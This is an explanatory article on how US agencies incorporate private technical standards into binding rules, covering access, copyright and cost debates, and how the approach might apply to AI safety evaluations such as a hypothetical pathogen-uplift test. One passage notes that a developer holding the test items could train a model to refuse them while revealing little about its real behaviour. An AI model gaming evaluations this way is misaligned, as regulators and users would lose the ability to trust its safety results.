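# Incorporating AI evaluation standards into US regulation by reference: reasonable availability, copyright and confidential safety tests

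## How a private standard becomes binding federal law

Incorporation by reference lets a United States federal agency make a document binding by citing it in a rule instead of printing it there. The document is usually a technical standard, such as a test method, an electrical code or a fuel specification. Most come from private standards bodies such as ASTM International or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress, these bodies gather experts and interested parties to agree on a text, and often pay for the work by selling copies. The practice is common. One section of the federal air-pollution rules has more than 200 ASTM entries.

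Federal rules appear first in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and then in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), which arranges the rules in force by subject. According to Bremer (2013), an agency may leave a text out of both and still enforce it if two conditions are met. The text must be "reasonably available to the class of persons affected", and the agency must have the approval of the Director of the Federal Register, who heads the Office of the Federal Register (OFR) at the National Archives.

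AI developers, governments and independent laboratories have built tests of what the most capable AI models can do and how safely they behave. An agency that wanted to make such a test compulsory might try to incorporate it by reference. The public can usually buy the standards that agencies incorporate now, but many AI tests are proprietary or kept secret, and some are classified. As of December 2026, no federal rule appears to incorporate a test of this kind, so how the law would treat one is a matter of legal analysis.

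### One ASTM method, from catalogue to duty

The eCFR's *Incorporations by reference* (40 CFR 60.17) includes ASTM D5504-20 as item 185 in its list of ASTM standards. The method measures sulfur compounds in natural gas and other gaseous fuels by separating the compounds and measuring the light each gives off in a chemical reaction. The entry gives the method's title, ASTM's approval date of November 1, 2020, and the one section of the rules for which the method has legal force, § 60.4360a(c).

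The method was voluntary when ASTM finished it, so gas laboratories could choose whether to buy and follow it. That changed through an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on gas turbines, which the agency proposed on December 13, 2024.

An agency must address the standard when it proposes the rule, following the procedure in part 51 of title 1 of the CFR. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) revised part 51 to require that the preamble, the explanatory text before the rule itself, summarise the standard and discuss how interested people can obtain it or what the agency did to make that possible. The Director of the Federal Register then informally approves the proposed incorporation or returns the document.

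Public comment comes next, and it can change a rule. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) describes how the agency had planned to hold new turbines in Hawaii, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands to the mainland's stricter sulfur limits, but dropped the plan after commenters objected that island utilities depend on liquid fuels. Commenters can also argue about which private standard an agency should cite, and on what conditions, but they cannot edit the standard, whose wording ASTM had settled four years earlier. More technical proposals may draw few comments. EPA received 11 letters in two months after it proposed routine corrections to its test methods in April 2022.

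Under the Clean Air Act, a court reviewing the turbine rule will generally hear only objections that someone raised with reasonable specificity during the comment period. Challengers had until March 16, 2026 to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. An owner who faces an EPA enforcement case after that date cannot use it to challenge the requirement itself.

The agency needs the Director's formal approval for the final rule. It sends a written request, with the rule enclosed, at least 20 working days before it submits the rule for publication, and makes sure that OFR has a copy of the standard on file. The Director answers within 20 working days of a complete request. The citation must contain the words "incorporated by reference", identify the standard by title, date, edition, author, publisher and number, make clear that the standard is a requirement, and give a location where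 readers can examine a copy.

EPA published the final turbine rule on January 15, 2026, and the Director's approval took effect the same day. EPA found the ASTM standards reasonably available because people could buy or access them through ASTM, though the meaning of "reasonably available" is disputed. Anyone can also inspect the standards at EPA's reading room or at the National Archives.

The resulting duty combines EPA's own rules with a privately written test method. EPA wrote the emissions limit into section 60.4330a: most new turbines must not emit more than 0.060 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel burned, or must meet an equivalent limit per unit of energy produced. Section 60.4360a(c) cites the methods for measuring sulfur in the fuel, including the private standard D5504-20. EPA also decided how to count breaches. If an owner samples the fuel daily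 and one sample shows too much sulfur, every operating hour from that sample until the next sample that meets the limit counts as a period of excess emissions, which the owner must report. A measurement made with the private method can therefore put a company in breach of federal law if the result is above EPA's limit.

Each incorporation covers only one edition of a standard. Section 60.17 lists three editions of this method, from 2001, 2008 and 2020, each tied to different provisions. If ASTM revises the method next year, the 2020 edition remains the law for new turbines until EPA publishes another document in the Federal Register and the new text is available to the public. EPA must follow a similar process to correct its own errors, and in mid-2026 it prepared a 33-page correction of technical and typographical errors in the turbine rule (EPA, 2026).

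### The statute, and why Congress wrote it

Agencies' authority to incorporate standards by reference comes from 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1). If an agency does not publish a requirement that it should have published in the Federal Register, a person without "actual and timely notice" of the terms may not "in any manner be required to resort to ..." them. Incorporated text counts as published if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected thereby" and the Director of the Federal Register has approved its incorporation.

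Suppose EPA had told its inspectors to insist on D5504-20 without publishing the requirement in the Federal Register, and then penalised a turbine owner for using another method. The lack of publication would give the owner a good defence, unless EPA could show that the owner had received the terms beforehand, for example in a letter with the method attached. Such letters are little help to an agency that regulates thousands of firms it cannot name in advance, though they would be more practical with a handful of companies. Once the standard is validly incorporated by reference, the owner loses this defence, even if they have never bought or opened the standard.

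Congress added the exception in 1966 to reduce the volume of material in the Federal Register and the CFR, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (1979). Some agencies had already been citing outside documents without explicit authority. Congress required the Director's approval so that the exception would not undermine the system created by the Federal Register Act of 1935, in which one official publication gives everyone notice of the rules.

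The first procedures treated incorporation by reference as a narrow exception. In the Administrative Committee of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference*, published in June 1967, the Director undertook to read the exception strictly. References that only pointed readers to useful information could continue as before, without the legal effect of incorporation. An agency could incorporate published material to avoid repeating information that the people affected could already get, but not to avoid printing a proposition that the statute required it to publish in full. The turbine rule fits that pattern well, since EPA wrote the limit itself and incorporated ASTM's laboratory procedure. The current part 51 keeps the idea in softer form, with the Director assuming that incorporation is not intended to detract from the Federal Register system.

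Agencies did not always follow the procedure. By 1979, many CFR citations named old editions while the agencies enforced newer ones. OFR also lacked a complete file of the texts it had approved, because it had not required agencies to send copies until 1973. It therefore withdrew approval of every incorporation in the CFR, in stages between July 1980 and April 1981. Agencies that wanted to keep theirs had to apply again or confirm that the text on file was the one they enforced.

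### Why agencies choose private standards

Agencies are allowed to cite private standards in order to save paper. A later law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which took effect in March 1996, directs them to use technical standards from voluntary consensus standards bodies when they need such standards to carry out their policies, unless that would be inconsistent with other law or impractical. An agency that uses other standards instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal budgets and rulemaking.

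OMB's Circular A-119, which it last revised in 2016, contains the detailed policy and the definition of a voluntary consensus standard. What matters is the process that produced the text. It must have:

- openness, so that interested parties can take part on a non-discriminatory basis and can see how the process works;
- balance, with a broad range of participants and no single interest in control;
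- due process, including public procedures, adequate notice of meetings, time to review drafts, access to other participants' objections and a fair way to resolve conflicts;
- an impartial appeals process for procedural complaints;
- consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of comments and objections.

The turbine rule shows how agency staff apply the 1995 Act. EPA searched an American National Standards Institute database for private standards that could replace its own test methods. It found thirteen that looked potentially applicable but rejected them all as impractical, for reasons including lack of equivalence, documentation or validation data. It accepted another, ASTM D6348-12, as an alternative to its own Method 320 for analysing exhaust gases, but made several of the standard's annexes mandatory. Testers must also add a known amount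 of each target gas to the sample and repeat the test unless they recover between 70 and 130 percent of it. An agency can therefore adopt a private method and tighten it in its own rule where the method leaves more discretion than the regulator can accept.

Consensus is preferred but not required for a document to be eligible. Under part 51 an agency may seek approval for published data, criteria, standards, specifications, techniques or similar material, whether or not a balanced committee wrote it. A test from a single AI company or laboratory would not be ineligible for that reason alone. However, the 1995 Act would not favor its use, and the agency would have to defend its choice without being able to point to a process in which rivals and critics had taken part.

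### Weaker ways to use a standard

People often describe a standard as "adopted" by the government when something short of incorporation has happened.

- Guidance is an agency's advice, and it can recommend a standard without obliging anyone to follow it.
- Recognition is an agency's announcement that it will accept conformity with a standard as a way to show that a product meets a legal requirement, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.
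- A statutory safe harbour is a provision in which the legislature itself promises some legal protection to those who follow a standard.
- In a negligence case, a court may treat an industry standard as evidence of what reasonable care required, even if no agency has ever mentioned it.

Some incorporated standards serve only as references or guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service. ASTM D5504-20 falls somewhere between guidance and a strict requirement, because § 60.4360a(c) cites several other ASTM methods for sulfur in gas and the rule also lets owners monitor their exhaust continuously instead.

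### The parts of an AI test

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Laws often identify these models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to make the model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The full specification of a test for such a model, called an evaluation protocol, consists of a method, test items, a scoring rule and a threshold.

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a frontier model will help a user make a dangerous pathogen, and a laboratory offers it the following "pathogen test".

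- **Method.** The tester sends each request to the model five times, through the same interface that customers use and with the developer's safeguards switched on, and records every answer.
- **Test items.** The items are 200 requests for help with making or spreading a pathogen, written by biologists.
- **Scoring rule.** Three biologists read each answer without knowing which model produced it. An answer is a failure if at least two of them judge that it gives real help. The score is the share of failures among the 1,000 answers.
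- **Threshold.** The model passes if the score is 1 percent or less, which means ten failures at most.

A model that gives real help in 7 of 1,000 answers scores 0.7 percent and passes, while one that does so in 14 scores 1.4 percent and fails.

The turbine rule has the same parts, but they were easier for EPA to handle. EPA printed the threshold and the rule for counting breaches, and took the test method from ASTM. It had no test items to publish, because the test uses whatever fuel the turbine is burning, and knowing the method does not change the fuel's sulfur content. An AI developer who has the 200 requests, however, can train the model to refuse them and learn very little about how it will answer a new one.

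An agency that wanted to make the pathogen test binding would therefore have to determine whether it could incorporate the protocol's method, test items, scoring rule and threshold by reference, or only some of them.

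## What "reasonably available" requires

Congress did not define "reasonably available" or "class of persons affected", the terms that determine how accessible an incorporated text must be, and to whom. Peter Strauss of Columbia Law School and others asked OFR to define "reasonably available" in 2012, but OFR declined. Agencies therefore rely on custom and the procedural conditions in part 51, and someone who thinks a text is not reasonably available has little case law to cite.

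### The conditions in part 51

Most of the conditions are in section 51.7 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The material must be technical and "published", but part 51 does not define "published". A standard on sale to anyone plainly counts as published. A document that its owner shows only to chosen customers who promise to keep it confidential is much harder to describe that way.

In 2013 OFR proposed to loosen the requirement that incorporated material be technical. Commenters objected that agencies might then move the legal obligation itself into a private document and leave only a citation in the rule, so OFR kept the old list of eligible material. It did drop the condition, adopted in Office of the Federal Register (1982), that an incorporation substantially reduce the volume of material in the Federal Register. Since January 2015 the material has instead had to meet a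 looser condition, that it not make the Federal Register system less useful.

The people affected must also be able to use the publication. The Director considers whether it is complete and easy to handle, and whether it is bound, numbered and organised. One commenter called these criteria irrelevant in the age of the internet, and the Office of the Federal Register (OFR) answered that agencies still sent it paper copies. OFR's *IBR Handbook* (2018), which it replaced in 2023, gave more guidance on digital material. Under it, the Director would not approve a third party's website, or any site that generates its content dynamically. Open-source code could qualify if the agency identified the version and supplied a fixed copy, but software applications could not.

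Under section 51.1(f), each approval covers a single edition. That stops a private body from changing federal law by revising its own document, but the edition in force can become hard to find. One commenter told OFR that two-thirds of incorporated standards dated from 1995 or earlier and were now available only at the National Archives. OFR replied that resellers usually stock discontinued standards. It added that it cannot update another agency's rule or decide whether a newer edition serves the same purpose.

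Under section 51.7(b), the Director presumes that a publication by the agency making the rule is inappropriate for incorporation. The agency can overcome this presumption if the document meets the ordinary conditions and has "other unique or highly unusual qualities", or if the Federal Register's printing system cannot reproduce it. The Office of the Federal Register explained in 2014 that without such a rule, the Federal Register and the CFR could become a mere index to material published elsewhere. The 2018 handbook applied the presumption to documents from any federal agency, so a regulator could not easily avoid it by citing another agency's work. The presumption would matter for an AI test written by a government body.

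Section 51.5 requires the preamble to discuss availability. According to eCFR's *What is the proper language of incorporation?* (1982), the rule itself must also state where and how people can examine copies and readily obtain them "with maximum convenience to the user". OFR has never interpreted that phrase as guaranteeing free copies.

OFR relies on the rulemaking agency's analysis and does not investigate whether the explanation is right. It describes itself as a procedural agency that lacks the subject expertise and the familiarity with affected parties to judge availability case by case. Some commenters called this an unlawful delegation, because Congress gave the power of approval to the Director. OFR answered that it still requires a copy on file at its own office and another at the agency.

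### Buying, inspecting and reading on screen

Most readers who want an incorporated standard have to buy it. In 2017, the federal trial court in a copyright suit over incorporated standards noted that the ASTM standards at issue sold for $38 to $89 each and the National Fire Protection Association's for $39 to $105. A turbine operator can easily afford one standard, but the total grows when a rule cites many standards, or when a standard refers to others that the reader also needs. One commenter told OFR that obtaining incorporated material can cost several thousand dollars a year. OFR does not check the other documents that an incorporated standard refers to. It approves only the document that the agency cites directly, and leaves the agency to consider what else compliance may involve.

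People who do not want to buy a copy can inspect one for free, although their travel costs depend on where they live. According to the Office of the Federal Register (OFR)'s *Incorporation by Reference in the CFR*, anyone may make an appointment to read the material at OFR's Washington office during the first five years after the final rule. Paper copies then go to a records centre, and OFR retrieves them on request for another ten years. After that, they become part of the National Archives' permanent collection. The agency that made the rule must also keep a copy for inspection.

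Many standards bodies now let people read incorporated texts on screen for free, usually without letting them print. The 2018 handbook cites the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil and gas industry's trade association, which lets people view its federally incorporated safety standards for free and sells printable versions. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs a portal where people can read incorporated standards for free. Other standards bodies told OFR that they offered fee waivers, access through membership, or free viewing for a limited time.

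Access can change between the proposed and the final rule. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) made a rule on children's booster seats, it arranged with ASTM for commenters to read the proposed standard online during the comment period. For the final rule, the CPSC pointed readers to ASTM's shop and to the copy in its own office, so the binding standard was harder for a parent to read at home than the proposed one.

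Free read-only access may also be inadequate for regulated companies. The handbook warned agencies that it might not be enough by itself once a rule is final, because regulated parties must be able to use the material throughout the life of the rule. A laboratory technician following a method step by step, for example, may need to print it, annotate it and keep it at the bench. An agency might have trouble enforcing a rule if regulated firms could only view the text.

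### The petition for free access

Strauss submitted the 2012 petition on behalf of a group. Strauss (2012) followed it with a letter regretting that OFR appeared hostile to the request and had kept the group's proposed wording from the commenting public. The petitioners argued that Congress had allowed incorporation mainly to save paper, and that the internet had removed the reason for making readers pay. They asked OFR to:

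- define "reasonably available";
- approve only standards that anyone could read online for free;
- make agencies show that the text was freely readable during the comment period, in the online docket, on the agency's website or on the standards body's website;
- distinguish standards that a rule makes compulsory from those that merely offer one way to comply;
- link the electronic version of each rule to the text it incorporates.

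OFR asked for comments in February 2012, proposed a partial response in October 2013 and published its final rule in November 2014. It refused every request on this list, mainly because it believed that no statute required free online access and that it had no authority to impose the requirement itself. OFR also thought such a rule would make it harder for agencies to rely on private standards, as the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act directs them to do, and might force them to write their own. It believed that private standards kept their copyright after incorporation, though courts have since developed the law on who may copy them.

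OFR's other reasons were practical. Only the agency that issued a rule can amend it. If a standards body took its text offline, OFR could add an editorial note to the CFR but could not remove the rule. One commenter proposed that approval should lapse automatically whenever free access ended, so that private citizens could enforce the condition in court. OFR thought this would make it unclear which rules were in force. It had tried a similar approach from 1979 to 1982, approving incorporations for one year at a time, and had found the annual review unworkable.

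OFR feared that any definition of "reasonably available" would be either too broad to mean anything or so narrow that it stopped agencies from reaching agreements with publishers. It left "class of persons affected" undefined for much the same reason.

The petitioners did get more disclosure. OFR had proposed that agencies either describe their efforts to make a standard available or summarise it. After comments, it required agencies to do both, at the proposed and final rule stages. This puts the agency's reasons on record, where critics can challenge them, but it does not set a price above which a standard is no longer reasonably available.

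### Who needs to read the text

Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, and Strauss have made the fullest academic case for wider access. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. The people affected by a rule include those it protects, as well as the firms that must obey it.
2. Those people need the text, because a summary will not do.
3. A fee or a trip to Washington keeps many of them from reading it.
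4. The government could remove that obstacle and still have good standards to cite.

One argument for including the people a rule protects rests on the statute's wording. The same provision shields anyone who might be "adversely affected" by an unpublished requirement, and the Administrative Procedure Act uses almost the same words for people who may sue an agency. A commenter argued that "affected" should therefore cover everyone with a stake in the content. OFR replied that Congress had written "class of persons affected", which could be read as meaning those who must comply directly. It considered wider availability acceptable but not required.

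OFR's procedure covers more people than OFR reads the statute to cover. Agencies must address availability to "interested parties" in the preamble, and under the 2018 handbook they were to consider both regulated and other interested parties. The Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent federal agency that studies administrative procedure, used the same broad wording in its Recommendation 2011-5. An agency that ignored the public would therefore depart from accepted practice, but it is unsettled whether it would also violate the statute.

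Standards incorporated by reference can affect people other than the firms being regulated. Mendelson's *We Need Full Public Access to the Law*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, mentions bicycle helmet standards and the private lists that Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, uses to decide when to cover medications for uses that regulators have not specifically approved. These lists impose no duty on patients, but they may determine who pays for treatment.

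Mendelson (2014) argued in *Private Control over Access to Public Law* that public access is at least as important when private bodies help to write the law as when agencies act alone. In *Taking Public Access to the Law Seriously*, Mendelson (2015) added that these organisations can have narrow interests and closed processes, so citizens need to check what the government has accepted from them. Checking requires the full text, because someone who can read only the agency's summary cannot tell whether the agency left out a weakness. OFR introduced the summaries to help people decide whether they needed the full standard, and did not claim that a summary could replace it. It also pointed out that nothing prevented anyone from criticising a rule.

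Mendelson also objected to charging for the law at all, and in the 2014 article called this an "expressive harm". By putting a price on binding rules, the government sends a message at odds with democratic values, even to people who could afford to pay. In comments to OFR, Mendelson likened the practice to filing fees and poll taxes. This objection would apply even if every standard cost five dollars. It carries less weight for readers who regard the fee as payment for a useful technical document, roughly as the standards bodies do.

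Defenders of the present system have a stronger argument about cost for companies than for individuals. One commenter observed that buying a standard is cheaper than complying with the rule that cites it. That is true for gas turbines but irrelevant to a parent choosing a helmet. Even for businesses, the arrangement can look odd. *Private Standards Organizations and Public Law* (Strauss, 2013) gives the example of an employer who had to buy a standard from ANSI, at whatever price ANSI chose, to learn which colours the federal safety regulator required for workplace caution signs.

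The two camps disagree most about the last premise, because someone has to pay for writing standards. Standards bodies told OFR that they use sales revenue to pay for salaries, training and research. One commenter feared that bodies without this income would turn to corporate sponsors, who might want favourable standards, or to the government, which might make the standards political. Another doubted that free viewing would do lasting damage, since businesses would still buy copies to highlight and annotate, and would still need common standards for reasons unrelated to regulation. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulating by Reference*, Strauss proposed that the agency that benefits from a copyrighted text should pay to use it. This would move the cost from readers to taxpayers, but a commenter who favoured licensing conceded that small agencies might be unable to afford it.

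Bremer, who worked on the subject at the Administrative Conference, preferred that agencies negotiate with copyright owners. Some agencies had already persuaded owners to allow read-only copies online, both before and after a rule was final, and other agencies could do the same. Recommendation 2011-5 advises agencies to ask for permission to post a read-only copy in the docket, or to encourage the owner to post one. In deciding how much access a rule needs, an agency should weigh the stage of the rulemaking, the public's need to scrutinise the programme, the total cost of the documents and different readers' ability to pay it. If the owner refuses, the agency can look for another standard that meets its needs.

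Mendelson replied that voluntary access is fragile. A standards body can take a text down or start charging for it at any time, and it may require readers to sign a release, which could deter small businesses and members of the public. OFR acknowledged that it could not require standards bodies to post their texts. Negotiation has clearly widened access, but an agency has the most leverage before it adopts a standard, because replacing an uncooperative publisher's text once the citation is in force requires another rulemaking.

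Both sides were arguing about texts that anyone could obtain with enough money or effort. Mendelson accepted that the incorporated rules "are not secret" but objected that they were expensive and hard to find. The case for flexibility therefore assumes that the text can be obtained, which would not be true of a document its owner refused to sell.

### Pipelines, cryptography and bath seats

Congress has imposed roughly what the petitioners wanted once, for pipelines. A law signed in January 2012 barred the Secretary of Transportation, after a one-year delay, from issuing pipeline safety rules or guidance that incorporated any document the public couldn't read for free on a website. In August 2013 Congress extended the delay to three years and removed the references to guidance and a website. The law, 49 U.S.C. 60102(p), still requires that the documents be available to the public free of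 charge.

The pipeline regulator met the condition largely through agreements with standards bodies, many of which offer free viewing online. It continued to incorporate private standards, which is some evidence that free access would not end the practice. But the pipeline industry has a strong interest in keeping its own standards in the rules, and bodies that depend more on sales to outsiders might have refused such agreements. The pipeline law also helps OFR's legal argument, because Congress would not have needed a special condition for pipelines if "reasonably available" already meant free.

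Paid texts can become compulsory outside part 51, as they have in federal cryptography. FIPS 140-3 is the standard for the modules that encrypt sensitive government information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, published the previous version, FIPS 140-2, as a free document that contained the requirements. For FIPS 140-3, which the Secretary of Commerce approved in 2019, NIST instead referred to two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790:2012 for the security requirements and ISO/IEC 24759:2017 for the tests. ISO sells standards of that length for roughly 200 Swiss francs each. NIST's supplementary documents, which modify parts of the ISO/IEC text, are free.

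The Director of the Federal Register did not have to decide whether those prices were reasonable, because the Commerce Department announced FIPS 140-3 in a notice instead of a CFR rule, and incorporation under part 51 is possible only for rules in the CFR. The standard binds federal agencies in what they buy and use, so companies that want to sell encryption to the government have to meet it, and its commercial effect resembles regulation. FIPS 140-3 is a precedent for using the government's power as a buyer, but it does not show that OFR accepts paywalled security tests.

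The federal appeals court in Washington had a chance to consider the cost of access in *Milice v. CPSC* (2021). Lisa Milice, a parent, challenged the CPSC's 2019 update of its safety rule for infant bath seats, which incorporated a new edition of an ASTM standard without printing it. She argued that the government could not make law out of a text that the public had to buy. The CPSC answered in part that people could inspect the standard at its office.

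The court never reached that argument. Congress allows 60 days to challenge such a rule, and the judges dismissed the petition as too late because they held that the period started when the Commission published the rule, not when it took effect some three months later. The decision therefore does not establish that an ASTM price is reasonable, that office inspection is sufficient or that parents belong to the class of persons affected. A person who discovers the paywall only when the rule takes effect may already have lost the right to this kind of review.

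The bath seat rule is also an unusual case for the fixed-edition principle. Under a statute on durable infant products, ASTM's revision of a standard the CPSC has adopted becomes the mandatory federal standard after 180 days unless the Commission finds that it does not improve safety. The Commission then updates the edition in the CFR. An agency relying on part 51 alone cannot let a private body's revisions take effect almost automatically in this way.

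### The European judgment

The European Union's highest court has accepted an argument close to Mendelson's, under a different law. European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products following the standard meet the corresponding legal requirements. Manufacturers can generally prove compliance in another way, although that may be slower and more expensive.

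In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards related to toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On March 5, 2024 the Court of Justice reversed that judgment in case C-588/21 P and annulled the Commission's decision. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the rule of law and the principle of transparency created an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The judges reasoned that citizens may need the text to check whether a product complies. On that view, both manufacturers and the people a rule protects should have access to the standard.

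The ruling was narrow. The organisations had relied on the EU's regulation on public access to documents, which lets people request documents that EU institutions hold and allows a public interest to override commercial interests. The Court did not decide whether copyright protected the standards, and did not order the Commission to post every harmonised standard online. The American provision has no comparable balancing test, so a US court would have to base the same result on the words "reasonably available". The European reasoning could persuade that court but would not bind it.

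Standards bodies have contested the consequences of the judgment. In December 2024 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission sued the European Commission in the EU's General Court over the release of harmonised standards based on their texts. Many European standards reproduce international ones, so releasing a European standard can make public a text that ISO sells worldwide, including to companies that need it to comply with US rules.

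## Which AI evaluation documents exist, and why parts of them are secret

An agency wanting to cite an AI evaluation standard in December 2026 could choose among international standards, federal guidance, an industry benchmark and independent testers' protocols. Most of the documents that anyone can obtain give general advice about testing. The documents most like the pathogen test contain real test items and a way of grading the answers, but parts of them are secret.

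### Standards and guidance

The best-known international standard on AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It covers the policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and internal audits an organisation uses to manage its AI work, and independent auditors can certify that a company meets it. The certificate applies to the organisation, and the standard sets no tests for its models, so a certified developer could still release a model that helps users make a pathogen.

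The same ISO/IEC committee writes the 42119 series of standards on AI testing, which includes an overview. The committee has also planned parts on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and on judging systems that generate text from prompts. These documents help people plan and record tests, but leave the test items and pass marks to whoever runs the tests. National standards bodies comment and vote on the drafts, so ISO/IEC standards probably count as voluntary consensus standards.

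American guidance on testing language models comes mainly from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models and drafts voluntary guidance. On January 30, 2026, it released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, which are tests where software grades a model's answers to a set of questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The comment period closed on March 31. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and an international document from July still linked to the initial draft.

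A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, deals with the scoring rule. NIST's *New Report*, which announced it in February 2026, distinguishes two things a score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. NIST tried its statistical methods on 22 models and three benchmarks, and warned that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

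The distinction would matter for the pathogen test. A model with seven failures in 1,000 answers passes under the 1 percent limit. But if the agency treats the 200 requests as a sample of what malicious users might ask, it has to account for chance in which requests were sampled. A simple estimate of the standard error is the standard deviation of the 200 requests' failure rates divided by the square root of 200. If the seven failures come from seven different requests, the standard error is about 0.26 percentage points, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.2 percent. If five come from one request and two from another, the standard error is about 0.54 points and the interval reaches almost 1.8 percent. These intervals are crude with so few failures, but they show that a model can pass without clear evidence that its failure rate across all such requests is below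 the limit.

A scoring rule would therefore need to state which kind of accuracy it uses and how much uncertainty is acceptable. Generalised accuracy also suits a hidden test, because an agency could replace the requests with new ones from the same population without changing what the score is supposed to measure.

In August 2026 NIST released another draft, NIST AI 200-2, and took comments on it until October 6. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own evaluations. The method would be hard to use as a common legal test because two developers could follow it and end up with different tests.

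*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators more detailed advice. The network consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. The document defines an evaluation protocol as the full set of procedures for an evaluation, including the choice of items, the wording of prompts, how testers query the model and the scoring. The definition does not mention a threshold, and the document does not cover how to interpret results.

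It also leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents and human uplift studies, which measure whether a model helps people do something better than they could with other tools, such as an internet search. These are some of the most relevant tests for judging whether a model would help with a weapon or a cyberattack. An agency could cite the document for general testing practice, but it would not find a method there for testing the risks it cared about most.

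The network's advice also shows why testers can find it hard to specify an AI test method in advance. An evaluator may have to adjust the prompts to suit a model to find out what it can do, and the network asks evaluators to record each change and its effect. Using identical prompts for every model makes the procedure easier to enforce and leaves less to the tester's judgment, but may underestimate some models. EPA met a similar problem with the ASTM method for exhaust gases and dealt with it by making several annexes mandatory.

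### Benchmarks and protocols with hidden items

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closer to a complete protocol. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons wrote about 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 hidden prompts for official tests. It released 1,200 of the practice prompts under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them.

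AILuminate also has published grades. A system earns "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1 percent of its answers are unacceptable. The other grades compare it with a reference system. For example, "Good" means it gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as the reference. An agency that adopted one of these relative grades would also have to specify the reference system, or the legal limit would change whenever MLCommons chose a new one.

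METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, publishes an example protocol for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software. It has released some tasks in full and only summaries of others, so outsiders can see how a test works without having most of its content. The international network does not cover agent tests in its own document and refers evaluators to METR's protocol for them.

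Frontier developers run many of their own tests before they release a model and describe them in reports called system cards. A card usually lists the tests, outlines the method and gives the scores, but the company or contractor who wrote the test items mostly keeps them private. Developers also publish safety frameworks with thresholds, which they often define in words instead of numbers, such as whether a model would give a novice meaningful help with a weapon. The company decides which test results count as crossing a threshold. It can change its tests from one model to the next, which makes sense for research but would give a regulator no stable edition to cite.

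| Document | Consensus process? | Price or licence | How it changes | Which parts are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Probably | About 200 Swiss francs | Periodic review by ISO | Management requirements, to buyers; has no model test |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Probably | Sold by the part | New parts in preparation | General methods, to buyers; no items or threshold |
| NIST AI 800-2 | No, an agency draft with public comment | Free | Initial draft of January 2026 | General method; no items or threshold of its own |
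| NIST AI 800-3 | No, an agency report | Free | Published February 2026 | Statistical methods for scoring |
| NIST AI 200-2 | No, an agency draft with public comment | Free | Draft of August 2026 | Method for building a test |
| International network's best practices | No, government bodies | Free | Issued July 2026 | General method and scoring advice; no threshold |
| AILuminate | Doubtful; a consortium's working group | Sample prompts free to reuse | New versions when MLCommons decides | Method, grades and sample items; official items hidden |
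| METR's protocol and tasks | No, one organisation | Protocol free | When METR decides | Method and some items; no legal threshold |
| Developers' internal tests | No | Not on sale | Often with each new model | Outline of the method, and scores; most items hidden |

### Tests that the government keeps hidden

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. According to NIST's road map (2026), outside organisations can offer an original dataset that nobody else has, along with a task to perform on it, and get careful measurements of leading models in return. Developers who submit models learn how their models compare with others on the same data. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model.

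The first tests involve genomics, events in video, and quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, each task will have a specification document and public results. NIST will protect the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive but unclassified material. This keeps the test items hidden while anyone can read the specifications and scores. AITE is not a safety test, though, and NIST cautions against expecting results on its few tasks to carry over to new ones.

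CAISI tests models closer to the frontier. It made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. In May 2026 it announced new agreements that allow classified testing. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were not yet public. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards, much as the pathogen test would require.

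CAISI did publish some findings, including an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. The following month, press reports claimed that it had been ordered to stop. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center keep publishing its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public work had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. CAISI can publish findings without releasing the test items, so the press reports suggest that secrecy had started to cover results as well.

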